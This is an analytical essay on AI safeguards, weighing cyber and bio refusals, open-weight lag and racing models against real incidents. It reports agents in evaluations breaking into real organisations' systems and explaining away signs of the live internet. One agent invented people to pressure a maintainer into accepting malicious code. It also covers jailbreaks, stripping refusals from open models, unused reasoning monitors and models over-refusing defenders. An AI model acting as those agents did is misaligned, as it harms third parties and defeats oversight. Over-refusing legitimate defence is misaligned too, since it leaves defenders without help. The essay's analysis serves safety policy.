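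Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-based monitoring and had to work out what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its responders first sent the logs to frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code. The responders then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and, with its help, finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

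Hugging Face published this account on July 16, before it knew whose models had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on July 21, a day after linking the intrusion to its own test.

### The blocked responders

Before OpenAI came forward, David Sacks had concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security." Forlini also interviewed Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). Delangue said that a team responding to an attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get the team's account flagged, and that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his description of what responders need is convincing.

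But the episode supports a narrower claim than the one Sacks made. The safeguards hindered the analysis after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, and the company gives no estimate of how much time it lost before it changed models. It wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

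The break-in also provides no evidence of how much safeguards hamper attackers. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards itself, so the attacking models never had to get past the classifiers on its public products. Hugging Face had at first assumed, wrongly, that the intruder was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

Anthropic itself considers responding to a break-in benign, which is a good reason to make classifiers more accurate. Doing so will be difficult, because the log of an attack contains the same commands as the attack, and a criminal could paste in a log and ask how to make the commands work better.

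Models also refuse defenders' requests outside emergencies. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect computer networks. Models refused defensive requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most important tasks, at 43.8% for making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for analysing malware.

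These rates are high, but the study dates from March 2026, and Anthropic's newer models refuse almost no harmless requests in the company's own tests. The figures also cover only defenders. Showing that safeguards hamper defenders more than attackers would require a similar measurement for attackers, including those who give up or settle for a weaker model.

### Whether safeguards would have prevented the attack

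Supporters of safeguards point to the attack itself, in which models with reduced safeguards spent days breaking into a company unrelated to their task. An attacker with similar models could do the same on purpose. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

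This test is strong evidence of what such models can do, but weaker evidence that refusals were the missing protection. OpenAI reports that the classifiers on its public products would have flagged the models' answers as unsafe. That is almost certainly true, since the test consisted of writing exploits. But blocking those answers would have ended the test, and a developer needs the result to decide which safeguards the public version should have.

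After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its assignment. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. Instructions to stay within a task's limits needn't stop a model from attacking its assigned target, so testers could probably keep some of this protection and still measure the model's full ability.

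Poor isolation was the more basic failure, but OpenAI also missed several chances to limit the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After a more serious compromise of its research systems in early July, the company repaired some weaknesses and restarted the tests on July 7.

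OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack.

### Other tests that reached real systems

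OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases, in 141,006 test runs, of Claude models entering the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup of Irregular, an outside evaluator, had left the connection open. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models, in another of Irregular's tests, broke into a real website whose name happened to match that of a fictional target.

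The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on so that models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

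The testers had switched off the classifiers in all of these cases. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the first three of its four incidents. Its models still had their ordinary safety training, but this didn't prevent the incidents. The company at first attributed them mainly to the faulty setup. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

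These cases also show a limit of vetted access. Vetting checks whether a person is honest, and none of the testers meant harm. A penetration tester with an approved account could leave an agent working overnight on a hard assignment and later find that it had attacked someone else's network. Companies that lift classifiers for approved customers therefore still need to limit what the agent can reach and have a person or an automated system monitor it.

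### Who gains more from a capable model

Whether a model helps defenders or attackers more depends partly on the task. Reading the logs of a break-in mostly helps the victim, while running an intrusion against a live system mostly helps the intruder, except in authorised tests. Finding flaws helps both, and which side gains more depends on what Delangue calls a race "between finding and patching exploits".

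Attackers have an advantage because they may need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can search their own source code, often before they release a program, and a repair protects every customer who installs it. Anthropic's decision to let Fable search source code, but not compiled programs, therefore favours defenders.

The value of a safeguard then depends on how long repairs take. Suppose a new model can find a flaw that no earlier model could, and open-weight models catch up six months later. That delay is realistic, since AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The table shows how long attackers could find the flaw while it was still unrepaired, if both sides start looking as soon as they have a good enough model.

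| Who can use the new model | Exposure if repairs take 2 months | Exposure if repairs take 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 2 months | 12 months |
| Nobody until open-weight models catch up | 2 months, starting 6 months later | 12 months, starting 6 months later |
| Defenders at once, attackers 6 months later | None | 6 months |

A safeguard that blocks everyone equally only postpones the danger. The delay may help if people use it to prepare, but the critics are right that such a safeguard doesn't give defenders a lead. One that blocks only attackers can remove the exposure entirely if repairs are quick, but it removes only half for an owner who needs a year to make them. The benefit also shrinks as open-weight models catch up faster, and AISI measured their lag at six to ten months through most of 2025.

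The example understates the risk to owners who are slow to install fixes. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix is then in danger, even if attackers could never have found the flaw themselves. So giving defenders a head start in finding flaws can hurt the customers who install fixes last.

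Software makers sometimes fix flaws quickly. Willison (2026) noted on July 28 that one supplier's release notes already credited eight discoveries of flaws to OpenAI, which had been reporting what its models found. Installing the fixes can take much longer, for example in a hospital that can't easily take its equipment offline. A model that is better at finding flaws does little for that hospital unless the hospital also gets help testing and installing updates.

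### Arranging access before an attack

During a live intrusion, a lead of several months does not help a defender whose model refuses to read the logs. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme only after the attack, which lasted about four days. Even with Anthropic's two-day target for basic-tier applications, a victim who applied on discovering such an attack could lose much of the time available to respond.

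Explaining the situation to the model is no substitute for approval. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models refused more often when users said they were authorised to do the work, perhaps because the models treated the explanation as a sign of manipulation. It would be reasonable for models to ignore such statements, since attackers can make them too, but refusing more often penalises honest users for giving relevant information.

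Advance approval would probably remove much of the obstacle Hugging Face faced, since Anthropic's basic tier now covers this kind of work. A company should still test its approved account on old attack logs, because some classifiers stay on after approval. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, warns policymakers not to assume that American models are useful in live defence, and calls for tests based on the experience of working security staff.

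Some security specialists don't think vetted access is enough. Rob T. Lee, former research chief at the security training institute SANS, argued in a piece for SANS that companies need a tested model because an exception process is not a fallback. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, wants companies to have an open-weight model ready on their own machines, where no provider can block it in the middle of an attack. They also wouldn't have to send out their logs, which may contain stolen passwords and keys that still work. Sherman points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have denied Hugging Face the model it used.

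Lee's advice suits log analysis, where GLM-5.2 was good enough. It suits searching for new flaws less well, because a defender whose model is some months behind will miss some flaws that the best models can find. A large company can reasonably arrange both to run its own model and to have access to the best ones. Many small companies have neither the hardware nor the staff to run a capable model, and will call in an outside security firm when something goes wrong. That firm needs to have Anthropic's separate approval for client work before the client calls.

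## Whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere

Blocking an attacker's request protects people only if he can't easily get the same help elsewhere. For example, a criminal might have a 30% chance of breaking into a company with a leading model's help, a 28% chance with an open-weight model's help, and a 5% chance with neither. If the leading model refuses, he can switch to the open-weight one, so his chance falls by only 2 percentage points. If the open-weight model gave him only a 10% chance, the same refusal would lower his chance by 20 points. The reduction in his chance is the leading model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that from other available tools.

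Much of the disagreement between Andrew Ng and Anthropic is about the size of this number. Ng thinks it is small for dual-use work, while Anthropic thinks its best models can do some dangerous things that no other model can. Each argument is much weaker if its premise about the alternatives is wrong, and people can test that premise.

### The Amazon report on Fable 5

The best-known test followed the Amazon report of June 2026, which led the US government to impose export controls. Fable 5 had identified vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, it found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. These models included Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic tested at least eight models, some of them several versions old, and all of them could also produce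 the exploit demonstration.

If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that result, since it wanted the controls lifted. But Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at an AI security startup, had reached the same conclusion about two weeks earlier. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that he had seen no evidence that Amazon made Fable do anything that Opus, GPT-5.5 or Chinese models couldn't.

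Stamos also argued that Mythos stands out when given an entire large program, such as the Linux kernel or the Firefox browser, and left for hours to find many flaws and write complete working exploits. He said Amazon had not shown this ability. Using Mythos this way is expensive, and he cited a security company that said it had spent about a million dollars running it over its own code. Finding an individual flaw is a much more ordinary ability, and a model that writes code needs some of it to check its own work.

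Anthropic's announcement gives no success rates for the retest, and a model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts is much less useful than one that finds it every time. Testers who already know about a flaw can recognise the right answer immediately, whereas an attacker has to pick it out from the model's mistakes. So the weaker models may have been somewhat less helpful in practice than "could identify the same vulnerabilities" suggests.

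Even so, the stricter classifier seems to have done little against this technique. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had passed the retest, so a user could get much the same answer there unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervened. The new classifier may have made related jailbreaks harder and helped get Fable back on sale, but it could have had both benefits even if the Amazon finding wasn't dangerous.

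### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Developers and governments had no agreed way to decide whether a finding like Amazon's deserved an emergency response. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
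| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | One narrow target | Many targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or one or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | It takes specialist knowledge to find | It is already public |

The four scores together place a jailbreak on one of five levels, from "None" to "Critical", and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

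Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on it ends the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would provide no capability gain, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

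Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero by this standard, although it led Anthropic to take the model offline for more than two weeks. The scale would have been useful in June, but Anthropic drafted it after that dispute, and its most important criterion favours Anthropic's side.

Counting every available model as part of the baseline also creates a problem. Opus 4.8 is Anthropic's own product, and Anthropic could put stricter classifiers on it. If each developer excuses a weakness in its newest model by pointing to older models that it and its competitors sell, no developer has a reason to tighten the restrictions on any of them. The excuse is much stronger when the alternative is an open-weight model, because no company can restrict copies people have already downloaded.

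### Larger open-weight models and what they can do without refusals

An attacker can strip the refusals from an open-weight model, so the relevant alternative is the stripped version. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models before and after the removal of their safeguards. They call the difference in dangerous ability the "safety gap". Their main results are for biology, using five of Meta's Llama-3 models that range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

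| Measure | As released | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests the model complied with | Typically under 5% | Up to 95% |
| Correct answers on a test of relevant knowledge | About 55% for the smallest model, 85% for the largest | Little changed |
| Compliance multiplied by accuracy | Below 0.05 for most models | Increases with model size |

The knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. Multiplying a model's test score by its compliance rate gives a rough estimate of how often it would both agree to help and know enough to be useful. For example, if every stripped model complied with 95% of requests, this estimate would rise from about 52% for the smallest model to 81% for the largest.

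As released, the models had roughly the same estimated danger at every size, because their refusals hid the larger models' greater knowledge. A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen little sign that the larger models were more dangerous to release. The Qwen-2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the same pattern.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying compliance by accuracy is a crude way to measure danger. The knowledge questions are harmless, and a model that answers them well might do worse on dangerous ones. One Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, complied much more often than the others even as released. Two model families are too few to establish a general rule, and all of these models are now old.

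Anthropic's test of the much newer GLM-5.3 supports part of the result, since the model lost its refusals without losing significant capability. But the test covered only one model, so it doesn't show whether the gap still grows with size.

### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

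The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, but it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. So a lag measured on release day makes open-weight models look closer than they are on an average day. It also leaves out models that companies haven't released to the public.

Skill at attacking computers is different from general ability, and several groups have measured it separately. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 using an index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a newer result in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably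 to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Source | Open-weight model | Subject | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
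| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | 5 months |

The last figure is the time from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the publication of Kimi's weights in November. The two models performed about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into step by step. Neither completed the hardest range. AISI concludes that the lag has stayed about the same since July, while the models that anyone can download have become more capable.

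A reasonable estimate of the lag for cyber is about four to seven months, depending on the difficulty of the task. On AISI's short tests of specific skills in July, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

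A general index can be misleading about a model's ability at a specific task. Raschka estimates that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released. But The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin when the British and American institutes jointly tested how well it could write exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. Attackers can already use open-weight models for easy tasks, but they may have to wait longer than the average suggests for help with very hard ones.

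GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are cheaper for attackers to use than Claude Opus. One attempt at AISI's 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but on short tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 always solved, it cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Someone attacking thousands of targets might prefer a somewhat weaker model at a forty-fifth of the price. Attackers don't need their own data centre either. Stamos pointed out that GLM-5.2 is too large for ordinary home computers but that many companies rent it out cheaply.

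### What defenders do with the months

The months before open-weight models catch up are valuable only if defenders use them. Glasswing's first members got Mythos Preview in April 2026. Over the next few months, Glasswing members used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete exploits on its own.

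An open-weight developer can also give defenders some time by delaying a release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and let selected security partners use it in controlled environments in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but not to find and fix the flaws in most software.

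Even after defenders find a flaw, attackers can learn from the published fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes some security fixes for Firefox before it ships them to users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build attacks on six recent Firefox releases, with about $1,000 worth of computing. A user could be at risk just by loading a web page, and couldn't install the fix because Mozilla hadn't shipped it yet.

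The remedy is to shorten the delay by shipping fixes sooner or keeping them private until they are ready to install. That is largely up to software makers, and better safeguards on Claude wouldn't shorten the delay.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that some people called "Black October", including some in PHP and GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. He cites a report that emergency security teams were struggling to keep up, but thinks this looks like the system working, since more people were trying to repair the internet. He may be right, but a surge in disclosed flaws could mean either that defenders are getting ahead of attackers or that both sides are finding more. The number of successful attacks would be a better guide to whether defenders are ahead.

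Stamos asked whether software contains a finite pool of flaws that AI will eventually exhaust or whether each better model will find new ones, a question that matters even more in the long run. If the pool is finite, a few head starts of several months could let defenders make software permanently safer, and safeguards on finding flaws would matter less over time. If each generation of models finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need a new head start every time.

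In either case, the marginal risk argument implies that cyber restrictions should expire. Anthropic already accepts this for finding flaws, where its limits on Fable depend on what other widely available models can find. The same reasoning weakens the case for the ban on writing exploits, which Fable 5.2 still had in November, because GLM-5.3 could already write them. Anthropic can reply that its model would write better ones, and the results for Kimi K3 suggest that a large gap can remain on difficult exploits. But Anthropic would have to show that the gap still exists each time a stronger open-weight model comes out.

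### The evidence on biological weapons

In biology, the most direct evidence on what people can do with a model's help is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The trial put 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Most other tests measure what a model can write, which is further from the actual danger than what people can do with its advice.

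The result is reassuring about novices using those models. But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, so it doesn't prove that the models had none. It is also a poor guide to how much a model would help a trained virologist, who already has the practical skills that a beginner lacks. The models also dated from mid-2025, about a year before Fable 5.

Anthropic's later assessments are more worrying:

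- **Fable 5.** In August 2026, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that the person couldn't find anywhere else. It could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.
- **Claude Opus 5.5.** In its September system card, Anthropic treated this model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, which concerns chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist.
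- **Claude Mythos 5.2.** In November, Anthropic judged that this model had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

The trial and the assessments don't necessarily conflict. Newer models are more capable, and a model can outperform experts at a planning task without making a beginner competent in the laboratory. AISI has found that models outperform PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Such models may be most useful to someone who can already carry out their advice. Anthropic is also concerned about governments, and US intelligence agencies say several probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes.

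The claim of "significant uplift" is about marginal risk, but outsiders can't check it as easily as the claim about the Amazon report. After that report, Anthropic named the models that could do the same things, but its August announcement about biology includes no comparison with other companies' models. AISI warns that its estimates of the cyber lag can't be applied to other abilities, so they don't show how soon an open-weight model will match Fable 5 in biology.

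### Why cyber and biology may need different rules

A classifier that sends people to a weaker model reduces marginal risk only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task. In the Amazon case, the fallback model could find the same flaws as Fable. The fallback makes more sense in biology, where by August blocked questions went to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less useful to an attacker.

A few months' delay also does less good in biology than in cybersecurity, unless governments use the time to prepare for outbreaks in general. Software makers can repair flaws in that time, but developing a vaccine and giving it to most of a population is likely to take much longer than open-weight models need to catch up.

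The months gained by restrictions are more useful in computer security than in biology, and an AI agent can carry out a whole cyberattack itself, whereas a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, a laboratory and skill. Both points could support stricter rules for computer security. But each month of cyber restrictions also hinders people repairing systems under attack, and a mistake about one flaw can usually be corrected. In biology, the practical obstacles stop many attackers regardless of the model. This makes a disaster less likely, but doesn't reduce its size if a trained person gets past them.

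A developer often won't know whether help is available elsewhere. In computer security, it should usually allow a request if open-weight models appear able to do the same work, because a needless block hurts defenders immediately. In advanced biology, it should usually keep the block until it has good evidence that the help is already available, and send legitimate researchers through vetted access. The everyday medical questions that Fable once blocked don't need this caution, since any doctor could explain what a lab result means, for example.

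## Whether competition forces developers to loosen restrictions

When a rival's model does what a developer's own model refuses to do, the developer has less reason to keep the restriction. Attackers can use the rival's model instead, so the restriction prevents less harm, and the developer may lose revenue as customers switch. According to the racing argument, this commercial pressure is strong enough that all developers will eventually loosen their restrictions, even if every one of them would prefer that nobody did.

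### When each firm gains and both lose

A hypothetical example shows how competition could force developers to loosen restrictions. Two AI firms share a market worth 100. If both keep their safeguards, or both drop them, each gets 50. If only one drops them, it wins customers and gets 70, leaving 30 for the other. Each firm that drops its safeguards also adds a 10% chance of a harm that would cost each firm 150, such as a disaster that leads to a ban on their products. So each firm expects to lose 15 for every firm that drops its safeguards.

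| | Payoff if the rival keeps safeguards | Payoff if the rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps safeguards | 50 | 15 |
| Firm drops safeguards | 55 | 20 |

A firm is better off by 5 if it drops its safeguards, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop them, and each ends up with 20 instead of 50. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

The result depends on the 20 in revenue that a firm gains by dropping its safeguards and the 15 in expected harm that it bears itself. The other 15 in expected harm falls on its rival, and the calculation excludes any harm to the public.

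Developers can change the first number by making their classifiers more accurate, as Anthropic did in 2026, so that customers have less reason to leave. Suppose a firm that drops its safeguards alone then gets only 55 against its rival's 45. Dropping them now yields 40 instead of 50 if the rival keeps its own, and 20 instead of 30 if the rival drops them too. Keeping safeguards is the better choice in both cases, so competition can push a developer to make its safeguards less annoying instead of removing them.

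The example also assumes that loosening safeguards only moves customers from one firm to the other. If it also let customers do valuable work that neither firm had supported, the market would grow. If the market grew from 100 to more than 160, both firms would be better off without safeguards and would face no dilemma, although the public might still be worse off.

### What the formal models add

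The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

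Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to another team is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also runs the extra risk in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

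| Situation | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These races are more dangerous when there are more teams and more enmity between them. They are safer when μ is larger, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners. Surprisingly, teams take the fewest risks when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. If they know everyone's capability, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*, so it chooses very little safety when its lead is narrow.

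Companies that sell AI models compete for the same customers month after month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is closer to this situation than a race with one prize in which nobody can respond to anyone else, because it lets two firms change their speed of development at any time. A "safety threshold", which represents things like progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

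Two firms that start level with the threshold can race, or they can "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Which of these can last depends on the rate of disaster that racing would bring:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing can't last, because either firm would do better by racing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing can both last.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but constant racing can't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

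With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant disaster rate of 0.3 would therefore rule out lasting restraint at g = 0.5 and constant racing at g = 0.9. Between the cutoffs, competition doesn't force firms to race. Both prefer pacing, but each may race if it expects the other to.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster ruins both firms. That assumption fits a loss of control over a very powerful system, but not most of the harms that refusals and classifiers prevent. A scam or a sexualised picture of a stranger barely affects the profits of the company whose model produced it, let alone its rival's. Firms considering only their own losses would treat the danger from such harms as close to zero, and in that case the same reasoning predicts a race.

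Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy does, but the results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see what a rival is doing while they still have time to respond. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys an AI model can build up a lead before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh show that, at moderate levels of risk, pacing then lasts only if this delay is short enough.

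Whether firms stop racing also depends on trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop for good but can't be sure their rival is rational enough to do the same. When trust is low, both race until disaster. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because a firm may then prefer to wait for its rival to stop first.

Anyone with an account can find out within hours what a competitor's public model refuses, so a firm that loosens its refusals can't gain much from secrecy. Reduced-safeguard models that a company runs internally are much harder for its rivals to observe.

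*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one careful company can achieve alone. In its model, three labs compete to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. The common rule is the share that would maximise the labs' combined payoff.

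| What the labs do | Chance of catastrophe on the way |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| One lab follows the common rule, the others respond | 57% |
| All three follow the common rule | 6% |

In this model, restraint by one lab is useful but a poor substitute for a rule that binds every lab. The lone lab achieves 27% of what the common rule would. Its rivals also slow down somewhat, cutting their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%.

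The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that the labs race at the speed he assumes. The model therefore can't show that competition drives real labs. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain.

Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's two models are also about the pace of research. A lab can do research as fast as possible while its public AI system refuses to write malware. The results apply only to safeguards that slow the lab down, as secure testing and monitoring do, or that reduce the revenue that pays for research.

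*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such races by having paired participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results supported neither the researchers' prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, nor their prediction that attitudes to risk would explain who played unsafely.

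In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. Playing a short game for money differs from running a company, and in this game the risk fell only on the player who took it. Still, the main result is consistent with firms copying each other's laxness, and it suggests they might copy each other's caution too.

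### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Two leading developers have written the racing argument into their safety policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities the company regards as potentially catastrophic and what safeguards they require. A clause in the April 2025 version covers the case where another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

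- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI justifies the clause by marginal risk, since a rival's careless release raises the danger whatever OpenAI does and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The company says it included the third condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It does not list losing customers to a laxer rival as a ground for using the clause.

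A sceptic can read OpenAI's policy as permission to weaken its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful competitor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attacks in some area and a capable rival's stop 60%. The third condition alone would allow OpenAI to lower its own figure to 61%. The first condition might forbid that, but OpenAI itself decides whether an increase in risk is "meaningful", and several companies could each make a change that looks negligible on its own.

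The third condition still provides some protection. If two firms both adopted the clause, they could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a careless, capable developer with no such policy could lower the minimum for everyone else.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary safety reviews, where the three conditions don't apply. Under the framework, safety advisers are supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they assess whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. The thresholds for biology stay fixed, however, because OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A competitor's release can therefore change which safeguards OpenAI requires, but not whether it counts its own model as dangerous.

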